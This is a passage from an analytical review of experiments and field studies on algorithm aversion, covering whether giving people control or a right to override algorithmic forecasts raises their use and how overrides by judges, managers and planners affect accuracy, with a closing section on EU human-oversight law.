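If many participants thought the model and their own judgement were about equally good, an advantage worth a cent could have determined which one they chose.

It matters whether those people were close to indifferent or exactly indifferent. Suppose that everyone had a precise estimate of both errors, cared only about the bonus and expected to adjust perfectly. Then 21 of every 100 participants must have expected to beat the unchanged model by less than two percentiles, and only about three more by between two and ten. It would be odd for so many more people to fall into the narrower range.

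But people rarely have such precise estimates. Many participants probably had only a vague sense that the two options were about equally good. Any small advantage would then be enough to make them switch, and a larger one would have no further effect. This would explain why many more people chose the algorithm once they could adjust it, and why the limit on the size of the adjustment made little difference.

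This explanation doesn't rule out a wish for control. In the 2015 experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and in the human bet on the human. When that human was the participant, they may have slightly preferred to decide for themselves. If so, letting people adjust the algorithm might satisfy a real desire, though one worth only a few cents to each person.

Researchers could test this by paying participants 4 cents to accept the unchanged model. If take-up rose by about 20 percentage points, the right to adjust would seem to work like any other small incentive. If take-up barely changed, people would have to value the right for something other than the money they could earn with it.

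#### Overrated corrections

Participants may have thought their adjustments would help far more than they could. The laboratory participants changed about nine forecasts in ten, more than we would expect if they only wanted a safeguard against an occasional blunder. They must have thought the changes worthwhile, enjoyed making them, or felt that making them was their job.

If participants had understood the arithmetic, even the most overconfident would have valued the ability to adjust the model by up to two percentiles at no more than about 4 cents. Few probably did the calculation. They may have liked the idea of correcting the model when it was wrong without noticing that two percentiles would hardly matter when it was off by 17.5 percentiles.

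The experiments could easily have missed a preference for more control, because each participant knew of only one limit. Someone told only that she may adjust by up to two percentiles has no obvious standard for judging whether that is a lot. If she could choose between a limit of two and a limit of ten, she might well prefer ten. The third experiment has the same problem, because some people could choose a limit of ten and others could choose free use, but nobody could choose between them. These experiments therefore show that people told of a larger limit were not noticeably more willing to use the model, but they don't show that people don't want more control when they can see that more is available.

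#### Wording

The options also differed in tone. The can't-change group could choose to "use only the statistical model's estimated percentiles", while the adjust-by-10 group could use the same estimates, "adjusting them up to 10 percentiles if need be". The second wording omits "only" and suggests that adjustment is available when needed. Participants also had to type a sentence about the rules to make sure they understood them. Those in the can't-change group typed that they would "not be able to change the model's estimates", shortly after learning how large its errors were.

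The sentence may have put some people off a model they would otherwise have accepted. If so, part of the 21-point difference came from stressing the restriction rather than from allowing changes. A group told nothing about whether they could make changes would have shown how much. The possibility is worth taking seriously because two of the experiments in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic* (2024) show that the way researchers label forecasts influences whether people choose human or algorithmic ones.

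#### Work that counts for nothing

In the first two experiments, people who chose the unchanged model still had to enter their own forecast for each of the 20 students, although only the forecasts of people who chose an adjustable model affected their pay. If participants expected this, some may have rejected the unchanged model to avoid making 20 pointless forecasts. An adjustable model would remove this objection whatever its limit, which could also explain why the limit made little difference.

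Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025) make a related criticism of the all-or-nothing choice in *Not So Averse After All*. They argue that much of what researchers measure as algorithm aversion is attachment to one's own work. They gave practitioners two ready-made forecasts, one from a human and the other from either a second human or an algorithm, and asked them to use both in making their own. They found very little algorithm aversion when practitioners didn't have to discard a forecast of their own.

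Their argument doesn't fully apply to the adjustment experiments, because participants chose before making any forecasts and so had no finished forecast to be attached to. But people may also be reluctant to give up a forecast they expect to make, especially when they know how they will make it and have no idea how the model works. An adjustable model lets them keep some of their own reasoning in the result. Whether to call this wanting control or wanting one's effort to matter is partly a question of wording, but the two motives can differ. An officer whose colleague reads her notes before making the decision should be content if she wants her effort to matter, but not if she wants control.

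### What the experiments did not test

Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'* describes the research by Dietvorst and colleagues as an attempt to make people more likely to rely on algorithms. For that purpose, they only needed to show that the right to adjust works. In these experiments, the groups that had it also usually forecast more accurately, mainly because more of their members used the model. Explaining why the right to adjust makes people more willing to use the model would require measurements that the researchers didn't need for their purpose.

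The most important of these is how much people expected their adjustments to improve the model's forecasts. Participants estimated the model's average error and their own, but only after they had chosen and made all their forecasts. The researchers didn't ask them, before they chose, how large they expected the error to be if they adjusted the model. If they had, they could have checked whether people who expected no improvement still wanted the right to adjust. If those people did, the reason couldn't be that they overrated their corrections or hoped to earn more.

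The range of limits was also narrow. Dietvorst and colleagues note that fewer people might accept a limit of one percentile, and that more might accept a limit of 20. A limit of 20 would be larger than the model's average error, so it might be acceptable to some of the people who refused at ten because they thought they could do much better than the model. They add that people may not be willing to use models with much larger errors, and that professional forecasters would be especially worth studying. A participant who will never meet these students again has less reason to care about having a say than an admissions officer who has to defend her decisions every year.

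A supplementary study found that people were also more willing to use another person's forecasts when they could adjust them. So if people do want a say, the experiments don't show that this wish is specific to algorithms.

The most informative limits to test would be those close to zero. Take-up of the model may rise gradually as the limit goes from zero to two percentiles, or it may jump as soon as people can adjust the model at all. Only a jump would fit the idea that people want some control but don't care how much. In the online experiment, the right to adjust by up to a tenth of a percentile would earn people at most a fifth of a cent. If about 70% still chose the model after being told this, it would be hard to argue that they were doing it for the money.

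## Which kinds of control make people more willing to use an algorithm?

In the adjustment experiments, people could change a forecast after the model had made it. An employer could also let an admissions officer choose what the formula takes into account, contribute her own forecasts as data, monitor the formula's output and step in, or ignore it whenever she likes. All of these kinds of control should help if people simply want a say, but only some should help if they want to correct particular forecasts.

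### Changing the rule or changing the result

*The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* distinguishes between outcome control, which lets people appeal or modify a model's predictions, and process control, which gives them a say in how the model is developed.

Process control can change a forecast a good deal. In the earlier example, the two applicants scored 0.83 and 0.60 on the examination and 0.30 and 0.70 for grades, on scales from 0 to 1. With equal weights, their averages are 0.565 and 0.65. If the officer raises the weight on grades from 50% to 60%, the first applicant drops to 0.512 and the second rises to 0.66. This changes the rule for everyone, and if she has to set the weights before reading the files, she can't know whom the change will hurt. Outcome control lets her look at one applicant's forecast and change only that.

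In March 2021, researchers at Ostfalia University of Applied Sciences in Wolfsburg compared the two kinds of control. They asked 157 students to forecast the exact price of a share in ten periods, using four published factors, and paid up to €1.20 per forecast. The students knew that a computer's forecasts had earned at least 60 cents each in seven cases out of ten. Before starting, each student chose once whether the computer's forecasts or their own would determine their pay.

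One group had to accept the computer's forecasts as they were, and another could adjust each forecast by up to €5. A third group couldn't adjust the forecasts but could choose once, from four levels, how much weight the computer gave to investors' mood, one of the four factors.

| What students could change | Students who chose the computer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 of 52 (44%) |
| Each forecast, by up to €5 | 36 of 52 (69%) |
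| The weight of one factor, once | 31 of 53 (58%) |

Letting people adjust the algorithm's results raised take-up by 25 percentage points (p = .01), much as in the earlier experiments. Letting them control the weight raised it by 14 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .14). The researchers conclude that a general opportunity to influence an algorithm isn't enough and that people want the final say over results.

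The results don't support such a firm conclusion. The margin of error for the 14-point rise runs from about a 5-point fall to about a 33-point rise, and the 11-point gap between the two kinds of control could easily be due to chance (p ≈ .25). The researchers would have needed nearly 190 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 14-point rise. The students also knew that investors' mood affected the price only moderately, while the other three factors affected it considerably. The researchers acknowledge that students may have put little trust in such a minor form of influence.

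Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, tested two kinds of process control. Some participants could change the model's inputs, and others could choose the training algorithm, the procedure that derives a model from past data. Choosing the training algorithm reduced aversion, but changing the inputs did not. Participants with both process and outcome control were no less averse than those with only one.

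Most people know more about which facts help predict a student's grades than about which training algorithm suits the data. If participants had wanted process control mainly to improve the forecasts, we would expect them to have preferred choosing the inputs to choosing the training algorithm. This is a guess, but choosing a training algorithm may feel like choosing an adviser, while choosing inputs may remind people of what the model leaves out.

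Combining the two brought no extra benefit, which could mean that people want some say and don't much care how much. But near-indifference would produce the same pattern, as with the limits of two and ten percentiles. Early control may also partly replace late control. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) notes that users who can choose a model and its settings may be more satisfied and make fewer adjustments afterwards.

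When Cheng and Chouldechova repeated an earlier study of outcome control with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites that recruit people for paid online tasks, they only partly confirmed its results. Four studies in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Idaho also suggest that the effects of both kinds of control may be less robust than researchers had assumed, and that information about an algorithm's past performance may matter a great deal.

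### Asking workers for their forecasts

In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi (2019) tested another kind of influence at a company that runs drinks vending machines in the Tokyo area. Each week, an algorithm recommended which products to put in each machine, then updated its estimates using that week's sales. The workers had an incentive to increase sales but were free to ignore the advice. On average they didn't follow it, so revenue did not rise, although a simulation had shown that the algorithm could increase it.

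Kawaguchi also asked workers to predict the sales of new products and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting estimates. This made workers only slightly more willing to follow the algorithm, according to HKUST (2023), a summary from the business school of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

A starting estimate matters less as sales data come in. Suppose the algorithm treats a worker's forecast as equivalent to two weeks of sales. Then:

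estimate after n weeks = (2 × forecast + n × average weekly sales) / (2 + n)

If she predicts that a new tea will sell 30 cans a week but it sells 18, the estimate is 24 after two weeks and 20.4 after eight. Her prediction strongly affects the estimate at the start of the season but has little effect by the end.

These workers stocked the machines, so they could already override the algorithm, and using their forecasts can't have helped by giving them that power. They may have liked being consulted, or they may have thought that the algorithm now took account of what they knew. Their attitude may also have hardly changed. If a worker forecast that the tea would sell well, the algorithm became more likely to recommend it, but she might have stocked it anyway. Her choices would then match the recommendations more often only because her forecasts had changed the recommendations.

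HKUST (2022) reports that high-performing workers were more likely than others to ignore the advice, but also more likely to follow it once the algorithm used workers' predictions. That is what we would expect if good workers thought they knew something the algorithm didn't. But the main reason workers gave for not following the advice was the extra work, which having a say in the algorithm doesn't reduce. Someone may therefore ignore an algorithm without distrusting it or wanting control.

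An employer could test whether consulting workers is enough to make them more willing to follow an algorithm's advice. It could ask a group of workers for forecasts, use the forecasts of only half of them, and tell each worker whether theirs were used. If both halves followed the advice more than workers who weren't asked, consultation alone would explain at least part of the effect.

### Monitoring and stepping in

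In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could check its output. They used the test-score task from the adjustment experiments. The 292 participants in Switzerland, mostly students, each made 20 predictions in four blocks of five. Before each block, they chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

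The 108 people in the delegation group had to submit the estimates unchanged, and they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. The 184 people in the human-in-the-loop group could change the estimates as much as they liked, and they chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often (p = .01). They were also more confident in the predictions they submitted, at 48 on a scale of 100 compared with 41, whichever source the estimates came from. (Their changes made the predictions less accurate.)

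The 7-point rise is much smaller than the rises in the adjustment experiments, but people faced a different choice. In those experiments, they chose between the model's forecasts and their own, and choosing the model was the only way to get a forecast they could adjust. Here, nobody could rely entirely on their own forecasts, and people who could adjust the algorithm's estimates could also adjust the human's. A general wish to have a say would have made both options more attractive and left the choice between them about the same. If the rise is real, it suggests that people especially want to check algorithms, even when they already prefer them to another person.

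The evidence for the rise is weaker than the p-value of .01 makes it seem. Each participant chose four times, for 1,168 choices in all, and treating every choice as independent gives a p-value of about .01. But some people chose the algorithm every time, and four identical choices by one person carry little more information than one. If everyone had chosen the same source throughout, a 7-point gap between groups of 108 and 184 people could easily be due to chance (p ≈ .2). The true uncertainty lies between these extremes, although a regression that took account of the block and participants' backgrounds gave the same result.

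The human-in-the-loop group also had less reason to choose carefully, because they knew they would receive the source they asked for only 60% of the time and the other source 40% of the time. Careless choices would have pushed the algorithm's share towards 50%, so this feature probably didn't cause the rise and may have hidden part of it.

### Refusing one forecast at a time

People could keep control by refusing an algorithm whenever they disagree with it. The earlier students in Wolfsburg could choose round by round whether to use the algorithm, though they had no say in the rounds they left to it. They used it in 46% of decisions. In the 2021 experiment at the same university, 44% of the students who had no influence over the computer accepted it for all ten rounds. Both groups forecast share prices and knew that the algorithm did well about seven times in ten. The comparison is rough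 because the tasks weren't identical, but it gives no sign that being free to refuse the next forecast makes people much more willing to use an algorithm.

Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2021), in *Beware of artificial intelligence's ability before you trust them*, showed participants an algorithm's forecast of a share price, then let them submit any forecast they liked. On average, participants relied about as much on a poor algorithm as on a good one, so complete freedom over the result evidently doesn't make people rely more on better algorithms. Experienced participants relied less on the algorithm than inexperienced ones.

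A human can also step in after the algorithm decides. In *Ex-Post Human-in-the-Loop Appeal Process*, Xia, Tomaino and colleagues (2023) contrast human oversight before a decision reaches the people affected with an appeal to a human afterwards. They argue that the earlier oversight compromises the algorithm's benefits. In admissions, reviewing every file gives an officer control over the decision, whereas an appeal only lets the applicant challenge it. Evidence that officers accept a formula they can adjust therefore doesn't show whether applicants would accept one whose decisions they can appeal.

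### Control compared with other remedies

In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experimental studies of ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations. They grouped the interventions by whether they targeted the person, the algorithm or the context, and found the largest effect, 0.55, for changes to the environment in which people interact with the algorithm.

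To compare the experiments on control with these averages, we can convert their percentages to the same kind of scale. If p₀ is the share who chose the algorithm without the intervention and p₁ the share who chose it with the intervention, a standard approximation is:

d = (√3 / π) × ln[(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) / (p₀ / (1 − p₀))]

| Intervention | Take-up without it | Take-up with it | d |
|---|---|---|---|
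| Adjusting test-score forecasts by up to 2 percentiles | 47% | 68% | 0.48 |
| Adjusting rental forecasts by up to 50 bicycles | 51% | 74% | 0.55 |
| Adjusting share-price forecasts by up to €5 | 44% | 69% | 0.57 |
| Setting the weight of one factor | 44% | 58% | 0.32 |
| Adjusting estimates from either a person or an algorithm | 66% | 73% | 0.18 |
| Seeing charts that explain the model | 60% | 64% | 0.09 |

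When people choose between an algorithm and their own forecast, letting them adjust the algorithm's output increases their willingness to use it about twice as much as the average intervention does. Adjustment also worked better than explanation in the bicycle study by Bohlen and colleagues, the only experiment here that tested both, although the estimated effect of the explanatory charts was very uncertain.

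The 0.55 for context can't be read as an estimate for control, because a right to adjust could belong in more than one group. Training users is presumably an intervention directed at the person, and explaining the model is presumably one directed at the algorithm. For future research, Capogrosso and colleagues suggest telling users how many other people found the algorithm useful, or describing the task in more objective terms, but neither gives people any control. The stock-index experiment by Castelo and colleagues provides some support for the second idea. None of the experiments in the table compared control with training.

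### Control that cannot affect the payoff

The most telling test would give people control that they knew couldn't affect their pay. For example, the officer could adjust the formula's forecasts and the university would record her figures, but her bonus would depend only on the original forecasts. If this made her more willing to use the formula, the reason couldn't be that she hoped to earn more or overrated her own corrections. No published experiment on algorithm aversion seems to have offered people this kind of control and measured how many chose to use the algorithm.

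The nearest evidence concerns satisfaction. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which users of social media news feeds were more satisfied when they had a control setting, whether or not it worked. This shows that people can benefit from the appearance of control. But users who think a setting works may also believe it improves their feed, so their satisfaction may come from the results they imagine. The Wolfsburg researchers, who chose not to deceive their students, suggest that future experiments might offer only the illusion of control. Such experiments would have the same problem unless they also measured how much people expected to gain from having control.

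In the adjustment experiments and in Wolfsburg in 2021, people who accepted an unchanged model still had to enter their own forecasts, which provides an accidental and imperfect version of the test. They could express an opinion that changed nothing, yet fewer than half chose the model on those terms. Just producing a forecast doesn't seem to satisfy people. But these forecasts were compulsory, and nobody presented them as a way to influence the model, so giving people a voluntary say might work better.

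There is also little direct evidence about current AI models. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* predicts that people who select a lower-performing AI model will be less satisfied than those who select a higher-performing one, even if the underlying technology is the same. Everyone in that comparison has a choice, so it can show the effect of expectations but not the effect of having a choice. The meta-analysis by Li and colleagues also doesn't suggest that involving users more is enough to raise acceptance.

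### Which features of control matter

Letting people change an algorithm's output is the best-supported way to make them more willing to use it. Such outcome control has increased use in several experiments with different tasks, while the evidence for process control is mixed. Being able to affect the result can't be the whole explanation, because changing a model's inputs also affects its forecasts but didn't reduce aversion in Cheng and Chouldechova's research. How much people can change the output seems to matter little, at least within the limits researchers have tried.

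Being asked for an opinion may help, but the vending-machine experiment doesn't separate this from having the opinion used. The effects of timing and visibility are even harder to assess, because a right to adjust usually combines them. In Wolfsburg, the students who could adjust the output made up to ten adjustments, each with a forecast in front of them, and could see exactly what they had changed. Those who set the weight did so once, before the first forecast. People also choose a training algorithm in advance, so if the effect that Cheng and Chouldechova found is real, control can make people more willing to use an algorithm even when they don't see each forecast first.

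Researchers could test whether the timing of adjustments matters by having two groups of officers make the same small changes to a formula's forecasts. One group would decide in advance to add two percentiles for every applicant with rising grades, while the other would decide applicant by applicant after seeing the forecasts. If both groups were equally willing to use the formula, timing would matter little. If only the second group were willing, the appeal would be in judging individual cases, which people can't do by choosing a formula's weights or training method.

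## Does a right to override make results better or worse?

People are more likely to use an algorithm if they can change its output, but their changes can make good forecasts worse. An organisation that cares about accuracy needs to know whether wider use improves forecasts more than the changes harm them.

### Weighing take-up against damage

Let p be the algorithm's take-up. Then:

average error = p × (error of those who use it) + (1 − p) × (error of those who refuse it)

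Giving people the right to override the algorithm raises p, the share who use it. This lowers the average error as long as people who refuse the algorithm forecast worse than people who use it. But the right may also raise the error of those who use the algorithm, including those who would have used it without that right.

The test-score experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues provide figures for every part of the formula. In the second experiment, 47% of participants who couldn't change the model chose to use it, compared with 70% of those who could adjust it (pooling the three limits on adjustment). The error figures come from the last round of the third experiment, in which participants had chosen their own method.

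| Arrangement | Take-up | Error of users | Error of refusers | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice, no adjustment | 47% | 18.2 | 24.5 | 21.5 |
| Free choice, adjustment by up to 10 percentiles | 70% | 17.9 | 24.5 | 19.9 |
| Free choice, unlimited adjustment | 70% (assumed) | 20.25 | 24.5 | 21.5 |
| Compulsory use, no adjustment | 100% | 18.2 | none | 18.2 |

The limited right to override lowers the average error from 21.5 to 19.9 percentiles, and nearly all of the improvement comes from more people choosing to use the algorithm. If the users' error had stayed at 18.2, the average would still have fallen to 20.1.

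With 70% take-up, the right to override stops improving results when the average error among users reaches about 20.3, which brings the overall average back to 21.5. That is almost exactly the 20.25 that the researchers measured among people who adjusted the model freely. On these figures, an unlimited right would gain about as much through take-up as it lost through bad adjustments.

More generally, if a right to override raises take-up from p₀ to p₁, it improves results as long as users' changes lose less than 1 − p₀/p₁ of the model's advantage over people's own forecasts. Here that advantage is 6.3 percentiles, and users can lose a third of it. In the laboratory experiment, where take-up rose from 32% to 76%, they could lose 58%. Where everyone already uses the algorithm, p₀ is 1, so any loss makes results worse.

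These figures combine two experiments, and the people in each row of the table chose that method themselves. Those who relied on themselves may have been unusually poor forecasters, and those who adjusted the model may have been unusually careful. The difference between 17.9 and 18.2 could easily be due to chance, so it does not prove that adjustments improve the model. In the first round, when the researchers assigned methods at random, people who adjusted by up to ten percentiles did about as well as the unchanged model, but people who adjusted freely did significantly worse.

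The second experiment supports the main conclusion even without the combined figures. All three groups with a right to adjust made significantly smaller errors than the group without it, including the people in each group who refused to use the model.

Requiring people to use the algorithm would give better results than any arrangement that leaves them a choice, if an organisation could enforce it. An employer may be able to enforce it, but a company can't force its customers to follow an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues add that employees who have to use an imperfect algorithm may become dissatisfied or push for a change.

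The right to override is much safer when it is tightly limited. Participants who could adjust the algorithm's forecasts by up to two percentiles moved them by 1.33 on average. Even if every adjustment had been in the wrong direction, users' error would have risen only to about 19.5. With 68% of that group choosing to use the algorithm, the right improves overall results as long as users' error stays below about 20.1.

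### What people do to good forecasts

In the experiment by Sele and Chugunova, participants chose between a model and another person whose estimates were almost identical, so choosing the model more often could hardly affect accuracy. The experiment therefore shows the loss of accuracy from a right to override, but not its main benefit, greater use of the model. Estimates were off by 17.4 percentiles on average when participants had to submit them unchanged, compared with 18.0 when they could change them (p = .04).

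That loss is small given that participants changed 63% of the estimates and the average adjustment was 6.9 percentiles. Most of the good and bad changes must have cancelled each other out.

These participants did not focus their changes on the worst estimates. They changed 60% of the estimates that were off by 26 percentiles or more, compared with 64% of the others. When they changed an estimate, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles if the error was large and 11.3 if it was smaller. If participants had caught the worst mistakes, people who defend human oversight might have accepted a slightly higher average error.

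This is understandable, because the participants saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used, and nothing on the screen would have revealed that a student did far better than those facts suggest. The participants also received no feedback. They all judged the same 20 students, so a different set might have produced a somewhat different result.

### Overrides by professionals

Professionals have more experience than these participants, and often more information than the algorithm. Field studies of their overrides mostly compare the results of their decisions with the results they would have got by following the algorithm. These studies can't show how many people would have refused to work with an algorithm they couldn't override.

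Bail decisions provide some of the best evidence. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and criminal record, then recommends release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

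A judge who releases fewer people will see fewer of them reoffend, even if she has no skill at telling who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those released miss a court date or get arrested again. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, her discretion has raised the rate of misconduct from 17.5% to 20%.

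Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their results show roughly what would happen if every such defendant were released. The researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100% and repeated this for many scores.

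The researchers estimate that overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, so other legitimate aims can't explain the poor results. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes, which some judges might care about most.

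Letting only the good judges override would be difficult because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. Experience doesn't help identify them either, since the better judges had served about as long as the others. But the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Hiring managers seem to have a similar problem. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Turnover was costly for these firms because the median worker stayed only 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training.

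Introducing the test increased the time workers stayed by about 25%, even though managers could ignore its results. After that, 445 managers made 91,000 hires. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst, and a manager made an exception by hiring someone while an applicant with a better rating went unhired. Managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired workers who stayed 6–7% less time.

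Managers weren't randomly assigned different amounts of discretion. The researchers also saw only hires, not job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been second choices, hired after a green applicant turned the job down. But the result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this should have happened less often.

Hoffman and colleagues also compared applicants from the same pool. Green applicants who were passed over for a red one but hired later stayed about 14% longer than the red applicant, and yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants who were passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. A manager might reasonably accept shorter stays in return for more productive workers, but Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of this trade-off at the firms that recorded hourly output.

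In a field experiment at a car parts retailer, merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool also reduced profitability, by an average of 5.77% (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*). The overrides increased profitability for products in the growth stage but reduced it for mature and declining ones.

Supply-chain forecasts are the main exception to this pattern. Companies commonly use software to forecast demand for each product, and planners then adjust the forecasts for unusual circumstances. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and found that adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of them. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate.

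Fildes and colleagues also found that raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it, and that planners who raised forecasts were more often wrong about the direction. The researchers attribute this to optimism. Fildes and Goodwin had concluded in an earlier report on four supply-chain companies, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), that planners adjusted forecasts too much, and asked whether accuracy would suffer if planners made half as many changes.

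### When overrides help

Overrides are most likely to help when a person knows something that the algorithm doesn't. In Meehl's standard example from 1954, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who has just heard that he broke his leg should ignore the formula. Similarly, a planner who knows that a big customer is about to cancel should correct the forecast, often by a large amount. New products have little sales history to base a forecast on, which may be why the car-parts merchants did well with growing products.

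Extra information helps only if people can tell which parts are useful. In the bail study, the better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference in their results seems to come from how they used facts outside the algorithm. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic facts such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants.

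The admissions officer can be wrong about most of the exceptions she sees and still improve on the formula's forecasts, but only if the real exceptions are large and she doesn't see too many false ones. Suppose she replaces ten forecasts, and each replacement reduces the error by 20 percentiles if the applicant is a real exception and adds 6 if not. With two real exceptions, she removes 40 percentiles of error and adds 48, so the forecasts get worse. With three, she removes 60 and adds 42, so they improve.

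Limiting adjustments to two percentiles makes people more willing to use the algorithm and does little damage, but it would stop the officer from making the large corrections that help most. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that tight limits may not improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks. Letting her replace a few forecasts completely would suit her better, and in the laboratory this option attracted about as many people as limited adjustments did.

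People can also catch absurd outputs without any special information. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions algorithms that priced a textbook at $23 million and sold thousands of products for a penny, which cost many small vendors up to £100,000. Anyone checking the prices would have noticed. A forecast that puts a student at the 40th percentile when she will finish at the 70th is also badly wrong, but it looks ordinary. People's ability to catch absurd outputs is therefore no reason to expect them to catch errors like this one.

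### Experiments with AI systems

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. In most such experiments, a person sees the AI's answer and then makes the final decision, which amounts to a right to override.

On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Working together improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

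Matching the better of the person or the AI alone is a demanding standard. When the AI is better, an override right is being compared with compulsory use of the AI, the last row of the earlier table. But the combinations beat people working alone, so an override right could still improve results if people would otherwise refuse the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published up to June 2023, and AI models have improved greatly since. If the pattern still holds, overrides will now make results worse in some tasks where they used to improve them, because the AI has become better than the people who check it. Face matching, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person, may already be such a task. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier face-matching experiments and reports that people with AI help were never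 more accurate than the AI alone.

Better training might change this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis and found that most left out features that help people learn, such as telling them the correct answer afterwards. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that gave this feedback. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with good results when people also received feedback and with bad results when they didn't. The evidence is tentative because the studies differed in other ways too.

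If feedback does matter, some professionals are badly placed to improve because they can't see some of their mistakes. A judge can find out that someone she released was arrested again, but never whether someone she detained would have stayed out of trouble.

When the overseer sees the algorithm's advice may also matter. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Incorrect advice distorted their judgements, particularly if they saw it before making up their own minds. An overseer who records her own view first may therefore be more likely to notice that the algorithm is wrong. But she would have to judge each case herself, which removes much of the reason for using an algorithm.

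### Laws that require a human

European law gives some people a right to human involvement regardless of its effect on accuracy. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents or a contract makes the automated decision necessary, but in those two cases the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Sele and Chugunova note that commentators disagree about how effective the article is.

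Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people operating them can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system. These people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. High-risk uses include many decisions about university admissions, hiring and credit.

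These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

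The two articles give power to different people. If a university used an AI model to rank applicants, Article 14 would require a design that lets the admissions officer override the ranking. Article 22 could let a rejected applicant demand that a human look at the decision, but wouldn't let the applicant change it.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, objects to this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people can't do what most of the policies expect of them. In Green's view, such policies make matters worse, because they give governments an excuse to use faulty algorithms and a way to blame the employee who was supposed to catch the errors. Green would instead require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to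 show evidence that the planned oversight works.

The evidence on accuracy mostly supports Green. Oversight by the bail judges and the participants in Zurich made decisions worse on average. But his objection is weaker against a right to override that serves a purpose other than improving decisions. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a human should take part when following a more accurate AI would give better results, and allows that there may be ethical and legal reasons.

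One reason for a right to override, apart from accuracy, is contestability. If a model rejects an applicant, she may want to give her reasons to someone who can understand them and has the power to act. She can have a fair claim to this even if hearing appeals makes admissions no more accurate. A second reason is responsibility, since a person who could have changed a decision, unlike a program, can be asked to defend it.

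A recommendation can also shield the person who follows it from blame, which weakens the argument from responsibility. Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with judges feeling less exposed to blame when they could point to the algorithm. A judge who feels this way can override the algorithm but has less reason to feel answerable for how she uses that power. Green worries about the reverse case, in which an employee is blamed for errors she had no realistic chance of noticing.

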